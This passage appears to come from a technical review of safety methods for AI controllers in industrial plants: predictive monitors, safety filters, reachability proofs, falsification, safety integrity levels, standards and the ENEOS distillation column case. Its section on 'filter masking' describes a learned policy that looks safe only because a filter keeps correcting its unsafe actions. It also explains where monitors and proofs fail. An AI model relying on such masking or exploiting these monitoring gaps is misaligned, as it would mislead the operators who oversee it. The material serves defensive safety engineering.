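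MORTAR added an average of 1.3 milliseconds to each step, for a total of 8.8 milliseconds. This is fast enough for a robot that acts 60 times a second, which has 16.7 milliseconds per step. Nelder-Mead with 100 iterations took 28.1 milliseconds, which is too slow. Like a trajectory predictor, the prediction network needs new recordings for each retrained controller. It also needs them for each new task.

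Wang and colleagues claim no guarantee. Subtracting a conformal margin from the predicted score would be a clear improvement, but calibration runs recorded without repairs no longer represent the plant once repairs change the actions. The specifications define safety as finishing the task, so the results concern task completion more than danger. MORTAR is therefore best understood as a way to improve a controller's performance, and it would still need a backup controller for a real hazard.

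### Adjusting the action to the size of the predicted violation

The size of the predicted robustness can also determine how strongly to respond. Dong, Ma and colleagues, in *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction*, use it to adjust insulin doses in simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. This is a medical system with a conventional controller, but the method would also apply to a plant that responds slowly and has uncertain inputs.

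A neural network forecasts blood glucose for the next 30 minutes. It makes 30 forecasts, each with different connections randomly switched off, and their spread gives a range for each future moment. The monitor then calculates separate robustness intervals for the requirements to stay above 70 mg/dL and below 180 mg/dL. Dong and colleagues call their logic STL-U, for signal temporal logic with uncertainty.

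If the lower end of the predicted glucose interval is more than 20 below the lower limit, the controller stops the background insulin. If it is below the limit by a smaller amount, the controller gives 80% of the normal dose. It raises the dose to 120% or 150% of normal when glucose could become too high. When the forecast is so uncertain that glucose could cross either limit, the controller responds to the risk of low glucose first, because the rules for low glucose come first.

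In a one-week simulation of 30 patients, the share of time within the safe range rose from 90.9% to 96.3% for adults, from 80.9% to 85.2% for adolescents and from 63.6% to 74.8% for children. All three improvements were statistically significant. The number of hazardous episodes also fell in every group, but only the drop among adults was significant, and each group had only ten patients.

The rules for changing the dose follow medical guidelines, so a specialist can inspect and question them, which is much harder with MORTAR's gradient search. A chemical engineer could write similar rules for the reactor, such as reducing the heating by a fifth for a small predicted violation and fully opening the cooling valve for a large one. But nobody has proved that Dong and colleagues' rules always prevent a violation, and the children in the simulation still spent about a quarter of the time outside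 the safe range.

### Recent tests and the problem of hidden errors

Most recent tests of safety filters involve robots and vehicles. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a human driver raced a real car around an oval track while a learned barrier function corrected the steering and power. The filter slowed the car before turns and kept it on the track when the driver misjudged one. It mostly left the driver's commands unchanged on the straights. A human is a reasonable substitute for an unverified controller, but a neural network may make mistakes that no driver would.

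*Shield-Loco* (2026) describes a filter for walking robots that corrects the target instead of the action. The filter simulates the robot under its learned policy and, if it predicts a violation, searches for safer footholds. The policy still controls the joints. In a process plant, the equivalent would be to lower the AI controller's target temperature and let the controller keep operating the valves. This would make the correction gentler, but it would work only if the controller followed the new target reliably.

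There is much less evidence from process control. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a simulated system of four connected water tanks, a standard test for process controllers. It compares learned filters with a model-based predictive filter, over 100 runs for each setting. The commands that the filters had to correct came from a conventional controller with added random noise. This tests whether a filter can deal with bad commands, but an AI controller's bad commands may be more systematic than random noise.

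Learned filters can help where engineers have no usable barrier function. In one test in *FAITH* (2026), the safety rate was 21.5% without a filter. In another, a controller trained with the learned filter correcting its actions reached a safety rate of 100%. When the controller trained without those corrections, it performed its task less well and was slightly less safe, which is a reason to train the controller and the filter together.

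A controller trained in this way may come to depend on the filter. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a policy trained only with filtered actions performed well while the filter was active and much worse without it. A second policy, trained with both filtered actions and a reward for choosing safe actions itself, reached its goal without the filter in the example shown. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) calls the underlying problem filter masking. If a policy keeps proposing unsafe actions and the filter keeps correcting them, the plant records no violations, so the policy looks safe.

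A rising number of corrections is therefore a warning to operators, even if the plant has never violated its specification. It may mean that the AI controller is getting worse or that the plant has changed. Operators should record every correction and its size. Engineers should test each new version of the controller in simulation with the filter turned off, to learn how the plant would behave if the filter failed.

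## Verifying the AI controller before it runs

Engineers can simulate only some of the runs that a new version of an AI controller might produce, so they can miss rare faults. Suppose a reactor controller overheats the plant from one in every 10,000 starting states. A thousand simulations from random starting states would miss this fault about 90% of the time. A proof covers every state in a set that the engineers choose, such as all temperatures from 88 to 92 °C.

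Attempting a proof can expose a fault before the controller can endanger anyone at the plant. Developers then have weeks to retrain the controller, while an operator who gets a runtime alarm may have seconds. A proof also gives stronger assurance, because it covers every run that meets its assumptions, while a predictive monitor calibrated at 95% can give a wrong bound in one run in 20.

Neural networks suit this kind of analysis, despite their reputation as black boxes, because the weights are fixed once training ends and the network is then a known formula. A program can calculate limits on the formula's output, even though an engineer can't read the reason for an action from it.

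### Following a set of states through the loop

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the plant can reach from given starting states. For a plant with an AI controller, the program repeats four steps:

1. It takes the set of states the plant could be in now.
2. It calculates bounds on every action the network could output for a state in this set.
3. It pushes the set through the plant equations, which gives a new set containing every state the plant could reach before the next action.
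4. It checks whether the new set touches the unsafe states. If not, it starts again with the new set.

If no set touches the unsafe states before the time window ends, the proof is complete, because the sets contain every possible trajectory. If one does, the result is usually "unknown", because the plant may be able to reach an unsafe state, or the overlap may be in a part of the set that the plant can never reach. Such parts exist because exact sets quickly become too complicated to compute, so the program uses simpler, larger ones.

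### How the error grows with each step

Let x be the reactor's deviation from a target of 90 °C. Each minute the controller chooses a temperature change u, so the next deviation is x + u. The network has two neurons, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and its output is

u = −0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂.

This equals −0.5x, so the controller removes half the deviation every minute. If the reactor starts between 88 and 92 °C, it will be between 89 and 91 °C a minute later and will keep approaching 90 °C. The limit is 100 °C, so x must not exceed 10.

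The simplest program uses intervals. With x between −2 and 2, both neurons lie between 0 and 2, and u lies between −1 and 1. These bounds on u are exact, but when the program adds the intervals for x and u, it gets a next deviation between −3 and 3, although the true range is −1 to 1. The program doesn't track how the action depends on the state, so it includes combinations the controller would never choose, such as the strongest possible heating when the reactor is at its hottest.

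A better program bounds each neuron with straight lines that depend on x. For x between −r and r, h₁ lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + r/2, and h₂ lies between −0.5x and −0.5x + r/2. Substituting these into the formula for u gives

−0.5x − r/4 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + r/4.

The next deviation then lies between 0.5x − r/4 and 0.5x + r/4, which is never more than 0.75r from zero.

| Minute | True range (°C) | Computed with intervals | Computed with linear bounds |
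|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±2 | ±2 | ±2 |
| 1 | ±1 | ±3 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.5 | ±4.5 | ±1.13 |
| 3 | ±0.25 | ±6.75 | ±0.84 |
| 4 | ±0.13 | ±10.13 | ±0.63 |

At minute 4 the interval method's bound reaches 100.13 °C and the proof fails, although the controller is safe. The proof succeeds with the linear bounds, but their error also accumulates. Their range is 1.5 times the true range after one minute and about five times after four. The range itself shrinks only because this controller reduces deviations faster than the error grows.

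Splitting the starting set is a common remedy. If the program treats starting temperatures below and above 90 °C separately, one neuron is always zero in each half, and the linear bounds become exact. This example takes two calculations, but splitting each of 12 state variables in two would take 4,096.

### Barrier certificates

Reachability analysis covers only the chosen time window. A barrier certificate can prove that the plant stays safe for as long as it runs. It is a function B(x) of the plant's state that meets three conditions:

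- B(x) is at least zero for every starting state.
- B(x) is negative for every unsafe state.
- Whenever B(x) is at least zero, the controller's action leads to a next state where B is again at least zero.

Every trajectory therefore starts with B at zero or above and keeps it there, so it can never reach an unsafe state.

For the reactor, B(x) = 25 − x² works as a certificate. B is at least 21 for every starting state and less than −75 for every state above the temperature limit. Because the controller halves x, B never falls. The certificate therefore proves that the temperature stays between 85 and 95 °C indefinitely.

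The program needs to check only one step, so errors cannot accumulate, and even the loose linear bounds are sufficient. With these bounds, a deviation of at most 5 leads to a next deviation of at most 3.75, which is still inside the permitted region.

The difficulty is finding B. Engineers usually fix its general form, such as a polynomial, and use a program to search for the coefficients. The program must then prove that the conditions hold for every state in a continuous region when the network controls the system. If the search fails, the controller may still be safe. Runtime filters use similar functions but change the controller's actions to meet the condition, whereas a certificate shows that the controller meets it without those changes.

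### What verification tools could prove in 2026

The best recent evidence comes from ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition in which research teams apply their verification tools to shared problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) presents the results for plants controlled by neural networks. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same 64-core server. The systems had up to 12 state variables, and the time windows ran from 0.4 to 40 seconds.

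The table shows selected results for three of the tools, with computing times in seconds. "Violation" means the tool showed that the controller breaks its requirement.

| Benchmark | State variables | Window (s) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance | 6 | 5 | proof, 3.2 | proof, 2.9 | proof, 0.5 |
| Cart with rotating weight stays within limits | 4 | 20 | proof, 9.0 | proof, 2.9 | proof, 66 |
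| Double pendulum, wider limits | 4 | 1 | unknown | proof, 67 | proof, 825 |
| Robot avoids obstacle, standard training | 4 | 6 | proof, 412 | proof, 135 | unknown |
| Robot avoids obstacle, robust training | 4 | 6 | proof, 2.3 | proof, 22 | proof, 7.6 |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds a height | 12 | 5 | proof, 33 | proof, 3,466 | unknown |
| Airplane stays within limits | 12 | 2 | violation, 6.8 | violation, 6.1 | violation, 1.9 |
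| Spacecraft docking, speed limit | 4 | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |

At least one tool settled 10 of the 12 benchmarks for the full starting set, with a proof or a violation. One exception was balancing a pole on a cart, where the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the 10-second window. CORA found a proof only after the team shrank the starting set to 40% of its width in each dimension, leaving less than 3% of its volume.

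Nobody solved the full spacecraft docking problem, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the target. The simulated runs looked stable, but the set CORA computed grew too large to be useful. JuliaReach found a proof after the team halved the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit.

Results for the quadrotor varied greatly by tool. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, while CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set one hundredth as wide in each of the six uncertain variables, or a trillionth of the original volume.

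The robot results are probably the most useful for industry. Both networks are the same size and perform the same task, but one was trained on individual states and the other on whole sets of states. CORA verified the one trained on sets about 180 times faster. Developers who intend to prove a controller safe should therefore choose a training method that makes the proof faster.

A proof applies only to the control loop it describes. In a benchmark with a single pendulum, the network acts every 0.05 seconds, and the three tools in the table proved that it meets its requirement. The fourth tool, immrax, treats the network as acting continuously and found a trajectory that violates the requirement. Both results can be correct because they concern different loops. If engineers change how often a controller acts, they need a new proof. The immrax result for another benchmark, the attitude of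 a rotating body, is unclear because the summary table lists a violation but the text describes a proof.

Verification tools have recently improved more in speed than in the number of problems they solve. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez et al., 2025) states that the returning tools verified one more case than in 2024. In 2026, the set of solved cases hardly changed, but JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 to 14 minutes.

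### What this means for industrial plants

No network in the competition has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. Networks of that size may be enough for many control tasks, so the plant is likely to be the bigger obstacle to verification. A chemical plant can easily have more than 12 state variables, and splitting the starting set takes more computation with each one.

The short time windows are less of a limitation for slow processes. No benchmark except the pole on a cart requires more than 50 control actions. Fifty actions cover 0.05 seconds for a robot that acts a thousand times a second, but 50 minutes for a reactor controller that acts once a minute. Current tools may therefore be able to verify controllers for slow processes with few state variables, if the equations describing those processes are not too nonlinear.

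However, industrial plants are subject to disturbances, and the only benchmark that includes any is a simple vehicle model with a disturbance of at most 0.0001. Larger disturbances widen the computed set at every step. The proofs also assume that the equations describe the plant correctly, and ensuring this on real equipment is a separate problem.

For now, proofs make sense for small parts of a plant where failure would be serious, such as a single cooling loop. Backup controllers are also good candidates because they are simple and seldom change. An AI controller that developers retrain every month needs a new proof each time.

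### Searching for violations instead

Falsification uses simulation to search for an input that makes the system violate its specification. It takes much less computation than a proof because it only needs to run the simulator. The program chooses an input signal, such as a sequence of disturbances, simulates the plant and controller, and calculates the robustness of the trajectory. An optimisation algorithm then proposes a new input to lower the robustness. The search succeeds when the robustness becomes negative.

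One common algorithm, simulated annealing, changes the input slightly and keeps the change if it lowers the robustness. To avoid getting stuck in a local minimum, it also keeps some changes that raise the robustness. The probability of keeping a change that raises it by Δ is e^(−Δ/T), where T is a search parameter that falls over time. If a change raises the robustness by 1, the algorithm keeps it 61% of the time when T is 2 but only 14% of the time when T is 0.5.

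Engineers can replay and study any violation found this way. If the search finds nothing, the controller may be safe, or the search may have missed a violation.

Song and colleagues' 2022 benchmark is now a historical reference, but it shows this weakness clearly. Its nine systems are Simulink models with 56 to 919 blocks. Five originally used model predictive control, and most of the others used PID controllers or variants of them. The learned replacements were trained with several algorithms, including PPO, A2C, DDPG and TD3. The team tested the hard-safety requirements with two falsification tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo, using two optimisation algorithms in each. Every combination had 30 attempts of up to 300 simulations. The table gives the number of attempts that found a violation.

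| System and controller | Breach, Nelder-Mead | Breach, CMA-ES | S-TaLiRo, annealing | S-TaLiRo, SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel control, original | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel control, PPO | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, A2C | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car following, original | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Car following, TD3 | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Chemical reactor, original | 28 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
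| Chemical reactor, each learned controller | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

S-TaLiRo found no specification violations by the PPO fuel controller in 60 attempts, which used up to 18,000 simulations in total. Breach with the Nelder-Mead algorithm found a violation in every attempt, after about seven simulations on average. A developer who had used only S-TaLiRo might have concluded that the controller was safe.

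Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsification methods are not effective enough for AI controllers. The PPO and A2C results support this for particular tools, but Breach also found no violations in the original fuel controller. When every algorithm fails to find a violation, as with the reactor's learned controllers, nobody knows whether one exists.

The team also combined original and learned controllers. On the reactor, a controller that switched between them according to the situation violated its requirement in 25 of 120 attempts, compared with 118 for the original controller. Averaging their outputs reduced the violations to one. The team still recommends switching, which did best in most cases. But the reactor's learned controllers had no known violations on their own, so switching probably introduced some violations. Unlike the Simplex architecture, the team's switching method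 did not guarantee recovery.

### Faster searches and harder targets

Falsification becomes slow when a large network has to run thousands of times. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a tool called Synthify. Synthify first builds a faster proxy for the network from one or a few linear controllers, then uses the proxy to search for violations. Because the proxy is an approximation, a violation counts only if the real network reproduces it.

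Synthify also addresses a problem with how robustness combines requirements joined by "and". Suppose a car must keep its heading within 90 degrees and stay within 2 metres of the centre of the road. If the car easily strays beyond 2 metres, the distance requirement determines the combined value, and the search may keep finding the same violation and never test the heading. Synthify therefore works on one requirement at a time, usually picking the most promising but, with a small probability, picking one at random.

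On eight control systems, Synthify's success rate was 83.5% higher than that of PSY-TaLiRo, a leading falsification tool, for the same number of attempts. It found a single violation 12.8 times faster on average and covered 137.7% more of the individual requirements.

In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) studied whether AI controllers make verification harder. They compared conventional and learned versions of eight Simulink systems, most of which also appear in Song and colleagues' work. They report that the learned versions have 25.7% more blocks relevant to control and 20.5% more connections, but the averages in their table give increases of 21.5% and 13.8%. In two systems, lane keeping and the chemical reactor, the learned version is smaller. These counts measure the Simulink diagram and not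 the network, whose size matters more for a proof.

They also ran S-TaLiRo on three systems with eight requirements in total. It found violations of seven requirements with the conventional controllers and five with the learned ones, although another table in the paper gives eight and six. For the steam condenser, finding a violation took 0.2 seconds with the conventional controller and an average of 73.9 seconds with the learned ones.

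The learned controllers may take longer to falsify simply because they fail less often. The condenser's PID controller, by contrast, overshoots its permitted error, so almost any simulation reveals the violation. Yusuf and Gaaloul instead take the longer falsification time as evidence that AI makes faults harder to detect. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare controllers with known faults of similar size.

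The condenser also shows how much test results depend on the requirement. Song and colleagues found no violations by the condenser's learned controllers when they allowed an error of up to 0.5. Yusuf and Gaaloul required the pressure to stay between 87 and 87.5, and S-TaLiRo found violations in 24 to 29 of 30 attempts, depending on the training algorithm. The narrower band is the most likely explanation for the difference.

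### Repairing the controller before deployment

Developers can also use a violation to improve the controller. *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposes an offline method that, unlike MORTAR, changes the controller itself before it goes into service.

AutoRepair begins with a simulated run that violates its STL requirement and finds when the violation starts and ends. It then searches for a replacement for part of the control signal, beginning no later than the violation, to get the highest robustness with the smallest change to the original actions. In one example, a car must stay more than 5 units behind the car in front but brakes too late, and the replacement signal makes it brake earlier.

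The program simulates the run again with the new signal and repeats the process if another violation appears. Once the whole run is safe, the program adds the corrected states and actions to the training data, and the developers retrain the network. Lyu and colleagues tested the method on six control systems and report that it repaired critical safety problems and made the systems significantly more reliable.

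The repaired run is safe, but retraining changes the network's actions in other states too and may create new faults. The developers should therefore repeat the falsification tests and any proofs. The method also assumes that the controller caused the violation. If the brakes were too weak, for example, no change to the training data would help.

### Comparing proof, falsification and monitoring

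Engineers can sensibly start with falsification, because it takes little effort and its results can guide repairs. They can then try to prove the most important requirements for small parts of the system, and use monitors for whatever remains unproven.

| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees | When the answer comes | How it scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Correct plant equations, a stated starting set, limits on disturbances, and an unchanged controller | Every covered trajectory is safe, up to the end of the window for reachability analysis or indefinitely for a barrier certificate | Before operation, and again after each retraining | Poorly with more state variables and control steps |
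| Falsification | A realistic simulator | Any violation found is real in the simulator; finding none proves nothing | Before operation | Well with larger networks, but long or complex inputs are harder to search |
| Online monitoring | Correct and timely measurements | A definite verdict is correct for the current trajectory only | During operation, and for a safety limit only when the plant crosses it | Well, because the cost doesn't depend on the network |
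| Predictive monitoring with conformal prediction | Calibration runs from the same distribution as operation | A lower bound on robustness that holds with a chosen probability, averaged over runs | During operation, possibly before a violation | Well with larger networks, but each retrained controller needs new recordings |

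## Keeping safety in independent protection systems

Functional-safety engineers usually assume that any controller, even a verified one, will eventually fail. They let the AI controller optimise the plant within limits and rely on separate, simpler equipment to prevent an accident when the controller fails. They give no safety credit to the AI controller or to a monitor that relies on a learned forecast, which means that they do not count on either to reduce the risk.

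This approach is attractive because the protective equipment needs no information about the neural network. If the reactor gets too hot, a safety controller opens an emergency cooling valve, whether a PID controller, an AI controller or an operator caused the overheating.

### Layers of protection

A process plant has several layers of protection. The design of the process can remove some dangers, for example by keeping little flammable material on site. The ordinary control system, which here includes the AI controller, keeps the plant near its targets, and alarms prompt an operator to act when it doesn't. If the operator fails too, a safety instrumented system automatically brings the plant to a safe state. Relief valves and containment walls limit the damage if that system also fails.

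Engineers estimate how often an accident will happen by multiplying the frequency of the initial failure by the probability that each protection fails. Suppose a control failure overheats the reactor once every 10 years, the operator fails to respond correctly to one alarm in 10, and the relief valve fails one time in 100. Without a safety instrumented system, the vessel would rupture 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If the company tolerates one rupture in 200,000 years, the safety instrumented system may fail in at most 5% of the cases in which the plant needs it.

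Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the alarm runs on the same computer as the AI controller, one crash can disable both, so the engineers have to leave the alarm out of the calculation. The safety instrumented system must then fail in no more than 0.5% of cases.

### Safety instrumented systems and their targets

A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and actuators. For the reactor, these could be a second thermometer, a small safety controller and an emergency cooling valve that the AI controller cannot operate. Each automatic response to a particular danger is called a safety function, and each time the plant needs it is called a demand.

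The international standard IEC 61508 sets general requirements for such systems, and IEC 61511 applies them to the process industries. Both grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). Each level limits a function's average probability of failing on demand if the plant needs it no more than once a year, or its dangerous failures per hour if the plant needs it more often or continuously.

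| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The reactor's 5% target falls in SIL 1, and the stricter 0.5% target falls in SIL 2.

For simple equipment, engineers can calculate the probability from failure records. Suppose the emergency cooling function develops a hidden dangerous fault once in 100 years, and technicians test it once a year. On average, a fault arises halfway between two tests and stays hidden for half a year. The chance that the function is out of order when it is needed is therefore about 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%, which just meets the stricter target. Testing every two years would double this to 1%, which is too high. In general, the probability is about λT/2, where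 λ is the rate of hidden faults and T is the time between tests.

This formula covers random hardware faults but not systematic ones, such as a wrong trip temperature or a programming error. A second identical device doesn't help against those, because it has the same error. Engineers try to prevent systematic faults through strict development and review, which is much easier when the protective logic is simple. A neural network's mistakes are mostly systematic, since a fixed network makes the same mistake every time it gets the same input.

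*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, points out that AI models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy, far short of what SIL targets require. It gives this as a reason railways don't currently use AI where they need higher SILs. Accuracy and hazard rates measure different things, because many wrong outputs are harmless, but the gap remains large after allowing for this. A network that makes one decision a second with 99% accuracy makes 36 wrong ones an hour. If only one in 1,000 of these were dangerous, the rate of dangerous decisions would still be 3,600 times the upper limit for SIL 1.

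The AI controller affects the risk even when engineers claim no safety credit for it, because its mistakes create demands on the protection system. IEC 61511 does not let engineers assume that an ordinary control system causes fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or roughly one in 11 years. The reactor calculation used one in 10 years. If the AI controller overheated the reactor five times a year, there would be 50 times as many accidents with the same protective equipment. Engineers who leave the AI controller out of the safety case therefore still need evidence about how often it fails.

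### What a predictive monitor would need to earn credit

A 95% guarantee does not establish that a predictive monitor meets SIL 1. The guarantee means that the monitor's bound is wrong in at most 5% of all runs on average, but the SIL target concerns only the runs in which the plant needs protection. If 20 of 1,000 reactor runs would overheat, the 50 or so wrong bounds that the guarantee allows could include all 20, and the monitor would fail on every demand.

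A monitor needs a measured miss rate on dangerous runs before it can be credited with reducing risk. Yang and Wang argue that their runtime monitor can serve as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, because it detects failures of the AI component and triggers a move to a safe state. In their simulations it missed 2 of 31 violations, or 6.5%, which would fall in the SIL 1 range. With so few violations, however, the true miss rate could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence, so the test does not support any particular SIL. The argument is still a reasonable starting point for certification.

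The measured miss rate is only part of the case. For the reactor, engineers would also have to show the following:

- The monitor has its own thermometer and can open the cooling valve without the AI controller. Otherwise, a thermometer stuck at 90 °C could mislead both.
- A forecast of overheating always triggers a fixed action, and this action completes in the time the process allows.
- The forecasting software went through a development process suitable for a safety function, including an independent assessment.
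- Technicians can test the monitor regularly. They can replay recorded dangerous runs, but the results say little about dangers that nobody has recorded.
- Nobody retrains the AI controller without reassessing the monitor, because a new policy can invalidate the recordings behind its forecasts.

The miss rate is the hardest item to demonstrate, because a plant couldn't record nearly enough dangerous runs to show that it meets the higher SILs. IEC 61511 allows engineers to credit a protective function in the ordinary control system with reducing risk by a factor of up to 10, without giving it a SIL. Designers could more realistically aim for this modest credit with a predictive monitor, provided that the failure it guards against couldn't also disable it.

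Engineers can also leave out the learned forecast and evaluate the STL formula on measurements alone. The program that does this is conventional software, so they can develop and review it under existing standards. "Always T ≤ 96" is the same requirement as an ordinary high-temperature trip, and adding a deadline takes only a few timers.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, built a prototype of this kind for a robot that works next to people. A large language model (LLM) helps engineers turn the text of a safety standard into a formula, but it has no role while the robot runs. The formula requires

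distance to the person ≥ v_max × T_stop + d_offset,

where v_max is the highest speed at which robot and person can approach each other, T_stop is the delay from camera image to stop signal, and d_offset is 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. If the robot and person approach at 2 metres a second, the delay is 0.1 seconds and the braking distance is 0.2 metres, they must stay at least 0.5 metres apart. Below the minimum distance, the robot stops. Just above it, the robot slows down. Two computers run the check independently, so one can protect the person while the other restarts.

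Huang and colleagues present this as a path towards Performance Level d, a grade for machine safety with the same hourly failure range as SIL 2, but don't claim certification. Their system still depends on a neural network to find people in the camera images, and the second computer protects better against a computer crash than against a mistake that both networks make. The formula also appears to leave out the person's movement while the robot brakes. If braking takes 0.4 seconds, someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.64 metres, which is more than the minimum distance.

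### Standards for AI in safety functions

The main international guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report notes that established functional-safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. It includes an example scheme that classifies AI by its role. The right-hand column of the table applies this scheme to the reactor.

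| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can decide automatically | Learned monitor that opens the emergency cooling valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, cannot decide automatically | Network that diagnoses a faulty safety thermometer |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | LLM that helps engineers write the trip formula |
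| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | AI controller whose mistakes trigger the trip |
| D | Fully separated from the safety function | Network that writes quality reports on another computer |

In TR 5469, one example of level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system. A predictive monitor that corrects the AI controller but is not credited with reducing risk would also be level C. Under the scheme, only level D AI may keep learning during operation.

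The scheme also sorts AI by how well engineers can assess it. Class I covers AI that they can develop and review under existing standards. In class II, existing standards cover only part of the work, and additional methods cover the rest. In class III, no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently. Deep learning models are more likely to fall in class II or III, so a monitor with a neural predictor would be difficult to certify at level A1.

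The report discusses many of the safeguards from runtime safety research, including non-AI backup controllers and barrier functions. For plants that respond slowly, it adds that a monitor must switch to the backup controller while that controller can still reach a safe state, which is the condition behind the Simplex architecture. A monitor may use AI, but engineers must then justify its independence from the system it checks.

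A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because existing functional-safety standards don't cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. BSI also says the scope covers all types of AI technology, with specific details on machine learning. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will contain the requirements, and engineers will use it alongside existing functional-safety standards. The existing SIL targets will therefore continue to apply.

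The series isn't ready for use yet. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples, is a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to its project page.

### Law and official guidance

Under the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, manufacturers need an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. Read literally, "self-evolving" may not cover a network whose weights stay fixed after training, so manufacturers should establish whether it does before they choose a certification route. The regulation also requires autonomous machinery to stay within its defined task and movement space. Engineers could write the movement limit as an "always" requirement and monitor it directly.

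The EU AI Act classifies some AI safety components as high-risk, including those used to operate road traffic or to supply water, gas, heating or electricity, and those of certain regulated products. The Act requires risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, logs, human oversight and adequate accuracy and robustness, and it mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. It does not require a formal specification. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for the traffic and utility components and to August 2028 for those of regulated products. An AI controller that only optimises a chemical plant may fall outside both groups if other equipment provides the safety functions, which gives companies another reason to keep AI out of those functions.

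Cybersecurity agencies are more cautious about AI in direct control. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US agency CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries advise operators of critical infrastructure that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to a system without AI.

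An STL requirement could supply such a threshold. If the robustness of the temperature requirement fell below 5 °C, for example, the reactor could switch back to its PID controller. CISA and its partners don't recommend a particular method for choosing thresholds, and their advice is voluntary. They also warn that current AI standards mostly address ordinary computer systems, and that AI may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

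### A distillation column under AI control

The best-known industrial example is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR and later to ENEOS Materials. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level stable and recover as much waste heat as possible. Changes in the weather made this difficult, and conventional controllers hadn't solved the problem.

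The industrial automation company Yokogawa supplied a reinforcement-learning controller. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an account from 2026, the companies introduced it in stages:

1. They built a simulator of the plant and trained the controller on it.
2. Engineers reviewed its actions and sent it back for training when its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.
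3. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand.
4. The controller then took direct control of the valves within rule-based limits.

Yokogawa (2022) adds that the companies checked the controller against past data, including what it would have done when problems occurred. The plant's alarms, safety systems and interlocks, which block an action unless set conditions hold, stayed active. Operators could stop the AI and return to conventional control. ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura told Control Global that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

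The AI controlled the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or a product outside specification. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators phoned during the test to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for almost a year, and the companies announced the controller's formal adoption in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller ran stably while outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and that it used 40% less steam than manual control. By 2026, Sakura had reported more than four years of use without problems related to the model.

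The companies reported these results themselves, and Yokogawa sponsored the 2026 account. According to the 2023 announcement, the same AI model could remain in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, but Yokogawa's customer story says that a new version started in April 2022. If the controller changed, the 35-day test is evidence about an earlier version.

None of these accounts mentions a formal specification or a monitor that evaluated one. The closest equivalent is that the controller keeps the liquid level within 5% of its target. Engineers could write this as "always |level − target| ≤ 5%", but it would mainly be a criterion for product quality and energy use. The published safety case is based on staged testing, simple limits and independent protection.

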